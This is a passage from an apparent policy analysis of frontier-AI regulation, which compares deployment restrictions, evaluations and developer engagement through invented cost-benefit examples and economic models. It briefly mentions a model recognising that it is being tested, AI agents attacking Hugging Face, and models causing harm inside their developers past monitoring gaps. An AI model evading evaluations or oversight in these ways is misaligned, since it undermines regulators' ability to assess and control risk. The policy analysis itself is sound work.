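Some apparent costs are transfers and don't belong in the total. A fine moves money from a company to the government without making society poorer. Similarly, if a restricted developer's customers switch to a rival, the rival gains much of the lost revenue. Society loses only the difference in quality and the trouble of switching. For programmers who lost access to Fable 5, that loss was too small for Hua to detect.

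Finally, officials **vary the uncertain numbers** to find out which ones would change the decision. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) illustrates this with an invented project called Willow, which has benefits of £3.54 million, running costs of £0.958 million and an initial investment of £2 million. The net benefit falls to zero when the investment reaches £3.54 million − £0.958 million = £2.582 million, so the investment could cost up to 29% more than forecast before the project stopped being worthwhile.

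HM Treasury calls this figure a switching value, and American officials call the technique break-even or threshold analysis. It's especially useful when nobody knows the probability of a disaster, because officials can calculate how high the probability would have to be:

> break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (share of events prevented × loss from one event)

If a restriction costs $1 billion and prevents 70% of events that would each cost $20 billion, it breaks even when the probability of an event is 1 ÷ (0.7 × 20), or about 7.1%. Officials then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below 7.1%, which is easier than estimating it.

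### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model, and there is a 10% chance that the release will lead to a $20 billion disaster within a year. For simplicity, suppose that one in ten such models is dangerous, and that a dangerous model always causes the disaster if nobody intervenes. The government considers three measures, each on its own:

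- **Blanket restriction** costs $1 billion, including everything users and defenders lose, and prevents 70% of disasters.
- **Evaluation** costs $0.05 billion. It catches 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Restricting a flagged model has the same cost and effect as a blanket restriction.
- **Engagement** with the developer costs $0.05 billion and prevents 30% of disasters.

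Evaluation comes in two versions. In the first, the government can restrict models and does so whenever one is flagged. In the second, the government has no such power, and the developer voluntarily restricts the model in response to half the warnings.

The expected total cost of each option is the cost of the measure plus the chance of a disaster times $20 billion. With no measure, the chance is 10%, so the total is 0.10 × 20 = $2.00 billion. Blanket restriction lowers the chance to 3%, for a total of 1 + 0.03 × 20 = $1.60 billion. Engagement lowers it to 7%, for a total of 0.05 + 0.07 × 20 = $1.45 billion.

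If evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, they flag 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones. Restricting all 170 flagged models costs $170 billion, or $0.17 billion per model evaluated. Restriction fails 30% of the time, so 24 of the 80 dangerous models it covers still cause disasters. The 20 dangerous models that the evaluators missed bring the total to 44 disasters, or a 4.4% chance per model. The expected cost per model is therefore $0.05 billion for evaluation, $0.17 billion for restriction and 0.044 × $20 billion for disasters, which adds up to $1.10 billion.

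Without the power to restrict, developers act on warnings about 40 dangerous models and 45 safe ones. Disasters come from the 20 missed models, the 40 that developers were warned about but didn't restrict, and 12 of the 40 they did restrict. The disaster rate is therefore 7.2% (72 disasters), and the total is 0.05 + 0.085 + 0.072 × 20 = $1.575 billion.

| Option | Cost of the measure ($bn) | Chance of a disaster | Expected loss from disasters ($bn) | Expected total ($bn) |
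|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no measure | 0 | 10% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Blanket restriction | 1.00 | 3% | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Evaluation without power to restrict | 0.135 | 7.2% | 1.44 | 1.575 |
| Engagement | 0.05 | 7% | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Evaluation with power to restrict | 0.22 | 4.4% | 0.88 | 1.10 |

Blanket restriction prevents the most disasters, 70 per 1,000 models, but nine in ten of the models it restricts are safe. Evaluation with the power to restrict prevents 56 disasters per 1,000 models and restricts only 170 of those models.

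This advantage depends partly on the assumption that the danger is concentrated in a few models. If half of all models were dangerous, each with only a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance would still be 10%. But evaluators would then flag 450 models in 1,000, and the total for evaluation with power would rise to $1.38 billion. It would still be the cheapest option, but only by a small margin.

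### A test is worth what it changes

The two versions of evaluation use the same evaluators and the same test, but their expected totals differ by $0.475 billion. The whole difference comes from what happens after a warning. If *s* is the share of warnings that lead to a restriction, then

> expected total = 2.05 − 0.95 × *s*

in billions of dollars. If everyone ignores the warnings, *s* is zero and the total is $2.05 billion. The government would have done better to save the $0.05 billion and not test at all. Evaluation does better than engagement only if at least 63% of warnings lead to a restriction.

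In decision theory, a test's value of information is the improvement it makes possible. Without a test, the government's best option is engagement, at $1.45 billion. With the test and the power to act on it, the total falls to $1.05 billion before paying the evaluators. The test is therefore worth up to $0.40 billion, eight times its price. Even a perfect test, which led the government to restrict all the dangerous models and no others, would leave a total of $0.70 billion, because restrictions sometimes fail. No test in this example is therefore worth more than $0.75 billion.

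A test can change a decision only if some results put the probability of danger above the break-even probability and others put it below. Here, 80 of the 170 flagged models are dangerous (47%), as are 20 of the 830 that pass (2.4%). The break-even probability for a restriction is 7.1%, so it makes sense to restrict a flagged model and release one that passes. If officials would restrict a model even at 2.4%, or would refuse to restrict one even at 47%, they don't need the test.

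Timing matters for the same reason. A restriction comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights, so even a perfectly accurate evaluation would leave the total at $2.05 billion.

The example leaves out an important benefit of real evaluations: other people can act on them too. After AISI published its results for the two Astra models, the British government urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities faster. Evaluation without power would match engagement if such advice prevented about 9% of the disasters that remain under it. Officials who can't restrict a model should therefore make sure defenders hear about the findings.

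### Wrongly blocking and wrongly releasing

In this example, if an evaluator flags a safe model, the government restricts it needlessly, which costs $1 billion. If the evaluator misses a dangerous model, the $20 billion loss is certain. Restricting the model would have reduced the expected loss to $7 billion (the $1 billion cost of restriction plus a 30% chance of the $20 billion loss), so the mistake costs $13 billion.

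A miss costs thirteen times as much as a false alarm, which favours flagging more models. But safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a modest rise in the false-alarm rate adds noticeably to the total cost. The table compares the original test with two invented alternatives, one with a more lenient pass mark and one with a stricter mark.

| Pass mark | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged | Chance of a disaster | Expected total ($bn) |
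|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 3% | 5.8% | 1.30 |
| Original | 80% | 10% | 4.4% | 1.10 |
| Strict | 95% | 40% | 3.35% | 1.175 |

Per 1,000 models, the strict pass mark catches 15 more dangerous ones than the original, which saves $195 billion. It also flags 270 more safe ones, which costs $270 billion. The strict pass mark would be better if a disaster cost more than about $27 billion. A government should therefore decide how bad the harm would be before it sets the pass mark, and not leave that decision to the test's designers.

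Developers will also adapt to whatever test they face. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study how a regulator could exclude every provider that breaks a requirement and keep every provider that meets it, even though any sample of a model's behaviour can mislead. In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and earns it back through a licence whose value depends on the test results. A provider that knows its model breaks the requirement expects to lose money, so it stays out.

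Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can achieve both aims only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Many checklists don't meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires a service to refuse at least 75% of harmful requests in each of two categories, biology and hacking. One model refuses 95% of the biology requests and 60% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, refuses 77.5% in each category and passes. If the regulator tightens the rule to exclude the mixture, it will also exclude some providers that meet the original requirement.

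The proof assumes that providers know how their own models will perform and care only about expected profit. The experiments concern fairness and models' reliance on misleading patterns in data, not dangerous capabilities. Still, before publishing a rule, a regulator can easily check whether two models that would each fail alone could pass together.

### Which numbers change the answer

The size of the disaster is probably the most doubtful number in the example. If the loss is *L* billion dollars, then

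> blanket restriction = 1 + 0.03 × *L*
>
> evaluation with power to restrict = 0.22 + 0.044 × *L*

The two totals are equal when *L* is 0.78 ÷ 0.014, or about 56. If a disaster would cost more than $56 billion, blanket restriction has the lower total. At $100 billion, its total is $4.00 billion, compared with $4.62 billion for evaluation with power.

Preventing more disasters through blanket restriction is worth restricting 830 more models only if the disasters are large enough. Blanket restriction prevents more of them because the test misses some dangerous models. Under evaluation, 20 of the 44 disasters per 1,000 models come from models that passed the test, and blanket restriction would have prevented 14 of those 20. Officials could also use the strict pass mark, which has a lower total than blanket restriction until the loss reaches about $141 billion. A very large potential loss is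 therefore a reason to make the test stricter before turning to blanket restriction.

The same calculation for each pair of options, using the original pass mark, shows when each one is cheapest.

| Cheapest option | Loss from a disaster, if its chance is 10% | Chance of a disaster, if its loss is $20bn |
|---|---|---|
| Release with no measure | Below $1.7bn | Below 0.8% |
| Engagement | $1.7bn to $6.5bn | 0.8% to 2.2% |
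| Evaluation with power to restrict | $6.5bn to $56bn | 2.2% to 24% |
| Blanket restriction | Above $56bn | Above 24% |

Evaluation without power is never the best option, because it costs more than engagement and prevents slightly less of the loss. This holds for any estimate of the loss, but it could change if the developer were more responsive.

The ranges for evaluation with power are wide. Officials who disagreed about whether the chance was 3% or 20% could still agree on what to do. Some other numbers have less room for error:

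- **Cost of restriction.** If a restriction costs less than about $0.40 billion, blanket restriction is cheaper than evaluation with power. Past restrictions provide too little evidence to say which side of that line a real one would fall on.
- **Accuracy of the test.** If evaluators catch fewer than 53% of dangerous models, engagement is cheaper. Short time limits or a model that recognises the test could easily cause a drop of that size.
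- **Delay.** Evaluation with power is $0.35 billion cheaper than engagement. If delaying a release costs as much per week as restricting it, about $19 million, testing could hold up every release for 18 weeks before that advantage disappeared.

The baseline can matter just as much. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears halfway through the year. If disasters are equally likely at any time, each measure then prevents only half as many. If the costs stay the same, the total for blanket restriction rises to $2.30 billion, which is worse than doing nothing. Evaluation with power rises to $1.66 billion and engagement to $1.75 billion. A government considering a long restriction should therefore find out how soon rivals will catch up before it puts much effort into refining the other estimates.

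### The objection that the probabilities are invented

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how likely a new model is to cause a disaster. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about the probabilities, and HM Treasury accepts that estimating them is often "challenging and subjective". A table of precise totals can make guesses look like measurements, and officials can choose the probability that justifies what they already wanted to do.

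The US Environmental Protection Agency used a similar argument in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules. It said the figures suggested more certainty than was warranted, but it would still estimate the reductions in emissions. Critics accused it of valuing human life at zero dollars. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* considers much of the criticism overstated, since the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. But if officials compare dollar totals and leave one benefit out, they in effect treat it as worth nothing. A wide range of dollar values would have expressed the uncertainty without doing that.

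AI policy can handle doubtful probabilities in the same way, by publishing ranges and break-even points instead of a single total. Evaluators can also estimate how often they miss dangerous models by running blind tests on models whose abilities are already known. To estimate the chance of a disaster, Bommasani and colleagues recommend drawing on simulations, modelling and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened.

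Disagreement about the probability may also matter less than it seems. Suppose half the experts think the chance is 1% and the other half think it is 19%. The average is still 10%, so the expected totals don't change, because each rises linearly with the probability. If the government knew who was right, it would choose engagement at 1% and evaluation with power at 19%. On average this would save only about $0.03 billion, so a long study to settle the dispute probably wouldn't be worth the delay.

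### Losses that nobody can reverse

A 10% chance of losing $20 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $2 billion. Most governments would rather take the certain loss, which they can plan for. A government can reflect this preference by giving more weight to losses in a disaster. In the example, it would prefer blanket restriction to evaluation with power if it counted each dollar lost in a disaster as about $2.80.

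Some losses can't sensibly be priced. For these, officials can calculate the cost of making the harm less likely without putting a value on the harm itself. Blanket restriction costs $0.78 billion more than evaluation with power and lowers the chance of a disaster by 1.4 percentage points, so each point costs about $0.56 billion. Whether to pay that is a political judgement, but politicians would make it knowing the cost of the reduction in risk. If the potential loss is something like human extinction, even this comparison gives little guidance, and a fixed limit on the probability is a better basis for a decision.

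Mistakes also differ in how easily a government can correct them, since it can later lift a restriction but can't recall published weights. HM Treasury recommends decision trees for choices that are irrevocable or expensive to reverse. It also describes real options analysis, which estimates the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

For example, suppose more time would let evaluators catch 95% of dangerous models instead of 80%, with no more false alarms. That would lower the total from $1.10 billion to about $0.91 billion. Holding back a model that turns out to be safe costs $19 million a week, and about four in five models would pass. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lasts less than about 12 weeks. The 30 days available under Executive Order 14409 would be well within that limit, provided that officials could act on the findings.

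### Who pays

A total cost doesn't show who bears it or who benefits. The developer, its customers and defenders who lose a tool bear most of the cost of a restriction, while the people the restriction protects may never have used the model. The total for engagement may be low partly because it leaves out costs that the developer absorbs and nobody reports.

National appraisals also leave out many people abroad. HM Treasury defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. If the US government had appraised the Fable 5 order under an equivalent rule, it could have ignored most of the losses to users in allied countries, even though those users were among the order's main targets. A government that wants those allies to cooperate on the next model should still count these losses.

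HM Treasury allows officials to give more weight to costs that fall on poorer households:

> weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and one with twice the median income gets about 0.4. If the richer group bore the entire $1 billion cost of a restriction, that cost would count as $0.41 billion. Blanket restriction and evaluation with power would then have almost the same total, about $1.0 billion each. Officials must also show the unweighted totals, so that readers can see how much the weights change the result.

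Weights can't settle whether it is fair to burden one company's customers to protect everyone. But an appraisal that lists each group's gains and losses can show officials where to reduce that burden. For instance, if hospitals bear much of it because they lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, the government could exempt them from the restriction and recalculate the totals.

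## Testing whether a measure is enough for the goal

The measure with the lowest expected total cost may still miss the goal. In the worked example, that measure was evaluation backed by the power to restrict, and it left a 4.4% chance of a disaster within a year. A government that had set a limit of 1% would have to reject it.

### The example against a 1% limit

The starting chance of a disaster in the example is 10%, so a measure has to prevent at least 90% of disasters to meet the limit, and none of the options does.

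| Option | Chance of a disaster that remains | Share of disasters prevented | Highest starting chance at which the option would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no measure | 10% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Evaluation without power to restrict | 7.2% | 28% | 1.4% |
| Engagement | 7% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Evaluation with power to restrict | 4.4% | 56% | 2.3% |
| Blanket restriction | 3% | 70% | 3.3% |

The last column is the 1% limit divided by the share of disasters that the option fails to prevent. If the starting chance of disaster is above about 2.3%, the cheapest option doesn't bring it down to the limit.

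Blanket restriction comes closest, but it would have to prevent 90% of disasters instead of 70%. Suppose the government could achieve this by spending $1.5 billion instead of $1 billion. The expected total would be 1.5 + 0.01 × 20 = $1.70 billion, which is $0.60 billion more than evaluation with power. A government that won't pay the difference should raise its limit openly, because otherwise it will be claiming more safety than its policy provides.

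Strengthening a measure reduces the risk only from the routes to harm that it covers. Suppose that 15 of every 100 disasters would come from stolen weights, and that restricting customers doesn't prevent theft. Even a perfect restriction would then leave a 1.5% chance of disaster. Officials can check this early, because they only need to know whether the routes a measure doesn't cover account for more than a tenth of the original risk.

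They also need a margin for error. If a restriction prevents between 85% and 95% of disasters, the remaining chance is between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the middle of that range only just meets the limit. The government should decide beforehand whether the middle or the worse end has to meet the limit.

### How many months a restriction buys

People who can't use a restricted model can often wait for a comparable open-weight one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

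The gap is longer for cyber skills. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the figures don't show that the gap has grown since July.

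A restriction that begins on the day of release is therefore useful for roughly four to seven months before attackers can download something similar. If it begins three months after release, that period falls to one to four months.

Suppose a restriction works perfectly until an equally capable substitute appears and achieves nothing after that. If disasters are equally likely throughout the year, then

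> share of the year's disasters prevented = months until the substitute appears ÷ 12

A gap of four months would prevent 33%, and a gap of seven months would prevent 58%. Preventing 90% would take a gap of almost eleven months, longer than the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. On these assumptions, restricting one company's model can't meet the 1% limit for a full year. It could meet a goal that covered only the first six months, if the gap was that long.

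An average gap between models can be misleading about a particular task. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, CNBC reported in July. But in joint tests by the British and American institutes, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, though it helped with attacks without any resistance, according to The Decoder. One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. A government should therefore ask how far substitutes lag on the harmful task itself, and compare them with what attackers could get from the restricted model with its safeguards in place.

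The effect of substitutes also depends on how the government words its goal. The sample goal proposed earlier limits how much one service adds to the chance of an attack. Once an equally good substitute is available, the service adds very little, so it can meet that goal even though nobody is safer. If the goal instead limits the total chance of an attack, each new substitute makes the goal harder to meet.

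### What else a restriction leaves open

A restriction on users does not secure the model's weights. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A closed model of similar size would fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a thief would need only a few to run a stolen copy.

Most restrictions also leave the developer free to use the model internally, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. California's SB 53 sets no limit on the risk from internal use. A European recall would take a model off the market but would not necessarily stop its developer from running it in the laboratory. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use, but Congress has not passed it.

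American officials also have little power over foreign providers. They could threaten a Chinese developer's sales or chip supply, but neither threat would retrieve a model like Kimi K3 that is already public.

### Missed dangers, ignored findings and absent developers

Evaluation fails when evaluators miss a danger or when nobody acts on what they find. In the example, evaluators catch 80% of dangerous models. The other 20% cause disasters in 2% of all releases, which is already twice the limit, so no improvement in what happens after a warning would be enough. To meet the limit, the two rates have to satisfy

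> share of dangerous models caught × share of their disasters that restriction prevents ≥ 0.90

Even a perfect test would not meet the goal if restriction works only 70% of the time. To meet it with the strict pass mark, which catches 95% of dangerous models, restriction would have to prevent about 95% of the disasters that the caught models would otherwise cause.

It is also hard to prove that a test is this good, and doing so takes much more evidence than showing that the test is useful. In blind trials on models already known to be dangerous, evaluators would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the test catches at least 90% of such models. Few of these models exist, and variants of the same model would count for less because the test would tend to catch all of them or miss all of them.

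Engagement is limited by who takes part. If one developer that carries more than a tenth of the total risk refuses, engagement can't prevent 90% of disasters, even if all the others cooperate perfectly. Developers that agree may also withdraw later, as Anthropic did from its promise to pause. If five developers sign an agreement and each has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all five remain after a year is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. It is probably lower in practice if one departure makes others more likely.

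### Governments without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer in their country. They can block a foreign service, as Italy and Indonesia did, which may reduce harm caused by local people who don't bother to get around the block. But the block doesn't stop an attacker abroad from using the same service against the country's hospitals or power stations.

A small market also gives officials little bargaining power. Suppose a country supplies 0.5% of a developer's $40 billion in annual revenue, or $200 million. If officials ask for a safeguard that would cost $300 million, even a credible threat to block the developer's services for a year would not persuade a company that cared only about its profits. The EU can ask for much more because few companies would want to give up its market. Smaller countries could increase their bargaining power by making the same demand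 together.

These governments are better placed to evaluate AI systems than to restrict them. They can test any public service through an ordinary account. They can examine an open-weight model much more deeply, since they can download it, remove its safeguards and retrain it without asking anyone. But they need the developer's consent to test a closed model before release, and Britain's difficulties show that even a large and experienced institute can't count on getting it. When harm comes from abroad, an evaluation is most useful for identifying what to defend.

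### An economic model of testing, approval and liability

The economist Sergio Rebelo and his two co-authors noticed that governments' new AI frameworks each "tended to emphasize one solution", such as banning risky uses, requiring tests or making developers liable, according to Kellogg Insight. They built a mathematical model to find which rules would lead a developer to make the choices that are best for society. The latest version of their paper is a May 2026 preprint, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

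They assume one developer, *N* identical households and two periods. Each user gains a benefit *u*, after subtracting any harm that the product does to that user. Each additional user also exposes every household to some harm, for example by making fraud easier. Nobody knows how large this harm is, so let *h* be the amount that one household can expect to suffer from one more user. If the developer suffers as much as any household but ignores everyone else, then

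> the developer releases the product if *h* ≤ *u*
>
> society benefits from the release if *h* ≤ *u* ÷ (*N* + 1)

With 99 households and a benefit of $10 per user, the developer releases the product if *h* is at most $10, but society benefits only if *h* is at most 10 cents.

In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal the product's effects, but it causes more harm. In the second period, everyone sees the results and the developer can still withdraw the product. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, and that the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are.

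This disagreement undermines liability. Suppose the regulator expects a product with a $10 benefit to cause $20 of harm to other people per user. A developer that thinks the harm is a tenth as large expects to pay $2 in damages, so it releases the product. A tax set in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, could prevent that release. But a simple tax can't also make every developer run a test of the right size, because the right tax depends on what the developer believes. If the regulator asked developers what they believed, a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

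Guerreiro and colleagues find that mandatory testing with conditional approval solves the problem. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it caps the number of people in the test, then approves or withdraws the product based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, because every developer in the model wants a larger test than is best for society and so tests exactly up to the cap.

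### Why an earlier version favoured liability

In the January 2024 version of the paper's abstract, Guerreiro and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice. They wrote that approval alone was insufficient, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. By March 2025 they had replaced this with the present conclusion that taxes fail and that testing followed by a decision on release succeeds.

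The difference arises because the developer in the 2024 model also chose how novel a product to build, and greater novelty brought both greater benefits and greater uncertainty about harm. An approval rule comes too late to correct that choice. The regulator can reject products that turn out to be too harmful, but the ones it approves still do some harm. The developer bears only a small part of that harm, so it builds something riskier than society would want.

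Liability makes the developer pay for harm to everyone, which gives the developer a reason to choose the right level of novelty. But a company can't pay more than it has, so the 2024 model caps damages at the developer's revenue. After a test has revealed the harm, the cap causes no problem, because a developer that would lose all its revenue has no reason to stay on the market. Before a test, though, the developer can gamble, because if the harm turns out to be enormous, it loses only its revenue and other people bear the rest.

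The combination works so well because mandatory testing removes that gamble. The one drawback is that it delays some products that would have been safe to release immediately. This delay matters little if the test is short compared with the time the products will be in use.

The 2026 result doesn't refute the earlier objection to approval alone. The new version assumes the developer has already designed the product, so it leaves out the choice that made approval fail. Liability fails in the new version because of disagreement about risk, which the 2024 version left out. Real developers choose what to build and may also underestimate the danger, and neither version covers both. Both versions include mandatory testing in the recommended policy, so the paper supports testing more firmly than it supports approval or liability.

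### What the model omits

The model scores every outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will still count as optimal in the model even though it keeps useful products from people. A government therefore can't use the result as evidence that its view of the risk is correct.

Harm in the model also rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. This is plausible for misinformation or fraud, but one member of a test group could use an AI system to plan a catastrophic attack. An AI system could also cause harm during its developer's own tests, before it had any users.

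The model includes only one developer, so there are no rivals or open-weight substitutes, and withdrawal in the second period ends the harm completely. The paper also includes a special case in which nobody can reverse a release. Testing by partial release then has no value, so the rule is to allow the release only if its expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone. That case fits open weights better than the two-stage policy does.

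Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a developer limiting release to learn about risks. The example only partly fits, because Glasswing was mainly meant to help defenders, and officials had no formal decision to make about wider release at the end.

The paper acknowledges that dominant firms may influence regulators and that compliance may be expensive, but it doesn't model either, and it covers only one country. The 2024 version notes in its conclusion that national regulators can manage domestic harms without coordinating, but generally need to cooperate when use in one country harms people in another. Cyberattacks and pandemics are examples of such cross-border harms.

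### The argument for restraining training

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that release is too late to control the gravest risks. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), he focuses on models that, with or without modification, could cause a catastrophe or substantially help build another model that could. A model that can automate AI research would count even if it could not attack anything itself.

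Barnett argues that training a model is easier to monitor than running it. Training takes so many chips that governments could find and monitor the sites. Once the model exists, they would have to watch every cluster large enough to run it, and a few chips may be enough. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. He concludes that a successful system of control would most likely have to prevent such models from being trained.

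The system he describes would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. Governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes powerful models easier to train. They would also inspect one another. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was already catastrophically dangerous.

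The ban would need constant revision. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep that capability out of reach, governments would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years at the slower rate, or about every seven months at the faster one. The ban would eventually cover ordinary computers, so Barnett would restrict research as well.

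Barnett's point about copies is convincing, and it means that restricting deployment can't be enough if the goal includes preventing theft or harm inside the developer. His case for the alternative is weaker. Before a training run, nobody can tell exactly what the model will be able to do, so a computing threshold would stop many harmless models along with the dangerous ones. The United States and China would also have to accept intrusive inspections. Barnett concedes that their leaders are unlikely to agree to this today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

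He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. He does not ask them to stop training now. These steps would preserve the option of a ban, and they seem worthwhile even for a government that doubts it will ever need one, if they cost as little as he expects. He accepts that they are less useful to governments that would settle for much less certainty.

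### The argument that time for defence is enough

The opposing view is that a dangerous capability doesn't have to stay scarce forever. If a trusted-access release gives defenders enough of a head start to fix the flaws in their systems, the capability will do much less harm when it spreads.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose the danger is proportional to the number of systems that still have the flaws. To cut the danger to a tenth by the time a substitute arrives, defenders must halve that number about 3.3 times, which means halving it every two months if the gap is six and a half months, or every five weeks if the gap is four months. A government that relies on this argument should ask the members of programmes like Glasswing how quickly they are patching, and check whether organisations outside the programme are installing the patches.

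AISI has warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, The Decoder reported in July. A hospital or power station may not be able to take old equipment offline for repair within a few weeks. The next model may also find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders would have to succeed repeatedly.

The argument works best for cyberattacks, where a patch can reach millions of machines quickly. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine normally takes longer than seven months. The delay also gives no protection against a model that causes harm inside the developer's own organisation during that time. A government could reasonably decide that time to prepare defences is enough for one of these dangers and insist on restraint in training for another.

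### Goals and instruments

Each instrument can be sufficient for a narrow goal, but none is sufficient for the widest goals. The table shows what each instrument can do on its own. "Helpful" means the instrument reduces the risk or supports another measure but does not meet the goal by itself.

| Goal | Deployment restriction | Evaluation access | Developer engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a known flaw in a hosted model's safeguards | Helpful: limits use until the repair is ready | Helpful: checks that the repair works | Sufficient if the developer agrees and the repair holds |
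| Learn whether a model has a particular dangerous skill | Irrelevant: limits use but measures nothing | Sufficient if evaluators have an unguarded version and enough time | Helpful: can get evaluators in |
| Give defenders four months before a new cyber skill spreads | Sufficient if it starts at release, substitutes lag that long and nobody steals the weights | Helpful: shows defenders what to fix | Helpful: the developer may delay release but can change its mind |
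| Keep that skill from criminals for a year | Helpful: substitutes are likely within four to seven months | Helpful: tracks how close substitutes are | Helpful: rivals abroad may not take part |
| Keep a domestic developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights | Sufficient if it comes before publication and the developer obeys | Helpful: supplies the evidence for a ban | Helpful: works only while the developer agrees |
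| Prevent the theft of weights | Irrelevant: a thief doesn't need an account | Helpful: can find weak security | Helpful: the developer can strengthen security |
| Prevent harm by a model inside its developer | Irrelevant if it covers only release; helpful if it covers internal use | Helpful: can find gaps in monitoring | Helpful: the developer can pause or add controls |
| Protect a country with no frontier developer from attacks launched abroad | Irrelevant: a national block doesn't reach the attacker | Helpful: shows what to defend | Helpful, but a small market has little bargaining power |
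| Keep anyone from creating a catastrophically dangerous model | Irrelevant: it applies after the model exists | Helpful: tests during training can give a warning | Helpful: one developer may stop while others continue |

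## Combining the instruments and deciding when to escalate

No single instrument meets the widest goals, so a government has to decide which to use first and what would justify a harsher one. The best-known answer is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. It advises a regulator to begin with persuasion, keep sanctions in reserve, and escalate only on evidence that milder measures have failed.

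### Persuasion first, sanctions in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite draw the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and, at the top, the loss of a licence. Most cases should end near the base, partly because companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. When a company starts to cooperate again, the regulator moves back down.

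Some managers obey rules because they think they should, and others obey only when it benefits them. Punishing everyone from the start alienates the first group, but trusting everyone encourages the second to cheat. The regulator should therefore cooperate at first and get tougher only with companies that cheat, a strategy game theorists call tit for tat.

Suppose cheating saves a company *g*, the regulator notices with probability *q*, and strict treatment then costs the company *d* a year for *n* years. A company that considers only money complies if

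> *g* < *q* × *d* × *n*

If cheating saves a company $30 million, the chance of detection is 50%, and strict treatment costs it $10 million a year, the company complies only if it expects strict treatment to last more than six years. Persuasion therefore depends on a long relationship and a good chance of detection.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. A handful of developers deal repeatedly with the same officials, who need the developers' information. The EU's powers also form a rough pyramid, from structured dialogue through binding commitments to fines and recall. The United States had almost no middle steps in June 2026, when officials went from a telephone call to an order against two whole models in one afternoon. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with only a drastic sanction will rarely dare to use it, but in this case officials did.

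### When the first failure could be the worst

Responsive regulation relies on learning from failures, which is dangerous if one of them could be a catastrophe. Suppose officials move up one step after each serious failure and suspend a model after the fourth. If each failure has a 5% chance of being catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe before the suspension is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made this objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that a regulator facing catastrophic risks may need to go straight to the upper levels. Braithwaite himself later described starting at the base as a presumption that strong reasons can override.

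The theory also concerns misconduct, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has done everything officials asked. A regulator that got tougher only on uncooperative companies would not restrict such a model. For AI, it makes more sense to restrict a model according to how dangerous it is and to punish a company according to how it behaves. Officials should also act on early evidence, such as a failed safeguard test or a near miss, without waiting for harm.

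### Who can stop a model

The main proposals for combining the instruments all include testing. They differ most on what happens after a bad result.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes that the Commerce Department's evaluation centre eventually be required to test the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend mitigations but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If the centre missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants to preserve gradual releases and avoid relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper".

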